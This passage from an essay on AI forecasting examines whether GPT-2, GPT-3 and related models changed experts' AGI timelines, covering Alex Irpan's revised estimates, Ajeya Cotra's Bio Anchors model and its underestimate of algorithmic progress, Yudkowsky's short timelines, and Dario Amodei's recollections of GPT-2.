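The median moved only five years, but the chance of AGI by 2045 rose from 10% to 50%, a ninefold increase in the odds. Much of that increase came from correcting the old forecast. In 2015 he had allowed five years for the probability to rise from 10% to 50% and twenty for it to rise from 50% to 90%, a split he now called absurdly skewed. If he had allowed ten years for the first rise, as he did in 2020, the old forecast would have reached 10% in 2040 and about 30% by 2045. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3. That is still more than the factor of 1.8 for the stronger evidence in the worked example, but it reflects five years of research, not just two models.

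He did not list BERT or GPT-2 among his reasons. He thought he had been too confident in general, because research had surprised him more often than it should have. He had also neglected that researchers' tools keep improving, a point he took from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He now attributed 65% of progress towards AGI to computing and 35% to better algorithms, whereas in 2015 he had guessed half and half. He said he chose the particular years by gut feeling.

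Irpan's remaining reason, which is closely related to the two models, is that learning from unlabelled data removes the need for labelled data, which he had expected to hold back progress. He reckoned that a model ten times as large needed between 4 and 50 times as much data, and that labelling it all by hand would become impossible. BERT and GPT-2 had already shown that models could learn from unlabelled text, but in support he named three papers from 2019 and 2020 on learning from unlabelled images, followed by GPT-3. He had good reason to wait for evidence from images, since he wants robots to see and language had seemed to him a special case. In 2015, unlabelled data had produced useful representations of words but nothing comparable for images, and he still thought the most likely flaw in his reasoning was that the method might work much less well outside language.

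His argument used GPT-2 only as a point of comparison with GPT-3, so GPT-2 became informative in this way only after GPT-3 existed. Because performance had kept improving over the two orders of magnitude between the models, he thought it would not be strange if it kept improving over another two.

Irpan wrote that he had already changed his estimates before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but that GPT-3 prompted him to explain why. He did not think GPT-3 justified a radical change by itself, and transfer learning, for which BERT had become famous, had progressed more slowly than he expected. He therefore changed his estimates sometime between 2015 and mid-2020, and his account gives little reason to credit GPT-2 in particular.

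### Cotra's model and where language models entered it

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, produced the most elaborate forecast of the period. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work between May 2019, three months after GPT-2's announcement, and July 2020. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning software that could speed up the world's economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution had done. This definition is based on economic effect rather than ability, so transformative AI could arrive at a different time from AGI.

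Her report, known as "Bio Anchors", works out when the necessary computing will become affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computing capacity of the human brain, and another was all the computation done by animals' brains over the course of evolution. She weighted these estimates according to how plausible she found them. She then projected the supply of computing, adjusted for improving methods:

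effective computing = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The forecast date is when the supply of computation reaches the amount required. Language models informed the estimate of that requirement. Experiments on them indicated how much training data a model of a given size needs. Language models also represented the case that needs the least computation, because a model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that must learn from projects lasting weeks needs far more computation for each piece of feedback. The more work a system could learn to do from quick feedback, as GPT-2 had learned to write, the sooner transformative AI would be affordable.

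According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own view in 2020 was close to this, though she said her probabilities varied from day to day. They had risen considerably by her 2022 update, and *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported her new median of 2040.

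| Transformative AI by | Cotra's view in 2020 | Cotra's view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The odds she gave to transformative AI by 2036 roughly tripled in two years, while her probability for 2050 rose by only ten points.

GPT-2 cannot explain that change, because she knew about GPT-2 before she started. The 2020 column already includes GPT-2 and, in its final months, GPT-3. There is no comparable forecast of hers from 2018. The closest is a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra chose the year 2036 to check that claim. A rise from 10% to 15% would be small, and there may have been no rise at all, because Karnofsky's figure was a minimum and the two figures came from different people.

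Cotra attributed the change in her forecast between 2020 and 2022 partly to surprisingly fast progress, but she also lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. In 2020 she imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She could have reached that conclusion in 2019, without any new results.

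### What went wrong with the model

By 2026, Cotra's median forecast, in the 2050s, looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten examined why, using John Crox's comparison of her model's assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Her projections of spending and the price of computing held up well. Her serious error was about algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

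A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap the article discusses, would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. When Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it predicted AGI in 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work directly on improving it. Later research found that measured progress is slow on tasks where people have already made the easy improvements, such as the one in that study, and much faster at the frontier.

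The diagnosis is plausible, but it was made in hindsight. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 post lists about five changes to her model, none of which simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. She moved her median ten years closer without correcting that rate, which turned out to be the model's largest error.

Cotra assumed that larger versions of existing methods would probably be enough, which is the conclusion GPT-2's admirers wanted people to draw, and she still arrived at 2050. Her mistake was not about scaling, and this matters for judging GPT-2. The model could make her assumption more believable, but it could not show how fast algorithms would improve, and in her forecast that rate alone could move the date by a decade or more.

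### Forecasts that stayed where they were

Yudkowsky had short timelines before either model existed. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* calculated that this implied late 2028, if read generously as a median. If so, Yudkowsky's implied date moved by little more than a year over a period that included BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But neither statement was a considered forecast. He objects to the habit of swapping predicted dates, and the later remark was part of a warning that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI.

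Yudkowsky (2025) started that discussion with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been too long and that it had let them govern its funding. Someone with inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020, though it left out a great deal of variety. Others replied that the foundation had still directed much of its effort at the possibility of AGI within 20 years. Another participant pointed to a November 2021 post as the best public description of their own timelines at that date, and "broadly for several years before that too". If those years reach back to early 2019, neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 changed that person's forecast much.

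Forecasters whose timelines appear not to have changed may have shortened them earlier without saying so publicly. One participant in the thread recalled attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that openness would persuade others to join the race to build AI without persuading them of the danger. If this recollection is accurate, some well-informed people had shortened their timelines before GPT-2 and deliberately left no public record of it.

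Other forecasters shortened their timelines much later. *Updating my AI timelines* describes one who did so only after using language models, including ChatGPT. He had believed that one type of problem was a strong barrier for them, but found it about as hard as tasks on which they were already making progress. He attributed the change to his own earlier ignorance rather than to any major new ability in the model. He had previously built a forecasting model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, but had not trusted it. His account supports the suspicion, raised by the survey results, that people respond more to systems they have used than to results they have read about.

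### What people remembered later

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has described his reaction to GPT-2 several times. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, the investor Anjney Midha asked what had given him confidence that larger models would keep improving. "For me, the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019," Amodei replied. He recalled a test in which GPT-2 continued a list of translated sentences. He said its French was terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people concluded that it was a bad translation bot, but he and his colleagues thought it had grasped the pattern and could be scaled up without limit.

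Amodei gave a different history in the same year in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. It began at Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition and found that adding layers, data and training time improved the system in very consistent ways. He then saw the same pattern in robotics and games. For language, he said GPT-1 was what "really solidified and convinced me", because a little fine-tuning could adapt one network to many tasks.

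These accounts may fit together, though a third interview makes that harder to accept. Amodei could have believed in scaling by 2017, applied the idea to language after GPT-1 in 2018, and become confident when GPT-2 did tasks without fine-tuning. The interviewers also asked different questions, Midha about a particular moment and Patel about how far back the view went. But in Patel, *Dario Amodei*, from early 2026, he said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He added that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would put the document in 2018. He also said that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he was unsure, and thought of it as "a 50/50 thing", whereas in 2023 he had described the outlook after GPT-2 as something that "just absolutely has to work".

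None of the interviews includes his earlier probability, so the change to 50% could have been large or small. GPT-2 would have quadrupled the odds if he had given scaling a 20% chance in 2018, but it would have made almost no difference if he had given it 45%.

In the other recollections, people's reactions depended heavily on what they were waiting to see. In mid-2023 a commenter on LessWrong recalled mostly ignoring transformers until GPT-3 because they believed real AI would need a recurrent network. The commenter had found the language of the 2019 models quite impressive. They changed their mind because GPT-3 could learn a pattern from a single example and write passable computer programs, both of which they had considered impossible or far off. GPT-3's programming also surprised Amodei, although he had already expected a larger model to work.

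This testimony is good evidence that a reaction was possible and of the reasons behind it. Parts of it can be checked, such as Amodei's remark about the dictionary, which matches the score in the GPT-2 paper. But memories are poor evidence about dates, as the confusion over his document shows, and are almost useless for measuring a change in probability. They also come from an unrepresentative group. Interviewers ask Amodei about 2019 because his bet on scaling succeeded, and there is no comparable set of interviews with people who were certain about another method that failed.

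### GPT-2 or GPT-3

None of these people published a date for AGI shortly before GPT-2 and another soon after it, before GPT-3 could affect their forecasts. The evidence that GPT-2 changed minds consists of statements about methods. Schulman's statement is the strongest because he made it within the year and about himself. The stated dates changed later. Irpan published his new forecast after GPT-3, though he had reached it somewhat earlier, and Cotra's median moved between 2020 and 2022. GPT-3 also surprised Gwern, who had been more sympathetic to scaling than most.

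Overall, the larger recorded change in forecasts came with GPT-3 or after it. Some of the difference may be due to when people began writing their forecasts down. GPT-3 prompted Irpan to publish a forecast he had already changed, and nobody knows how many people changed theirs in 2019 without saying so.

OpenAI staff reacted differently from everyone else partly because they had access to the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, but the release did not change many people's minds. A reader in the forum discussion of Hao's article remembered a strange lack of enthusiasm among peers and academics, much like the reaction Howard had described in February.

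OpenAI's employees also had a more lasting advantage, because they could learn about larger experiments before publication. By the time Hao reported their vote, the laboratory had finished the scaling study of January 2020 and was three months from announcing GPT-3. An outsider at the end of 2019 could examine GPT-2 as closely as an employee could, but had to guess whether the next model would continue the trend.
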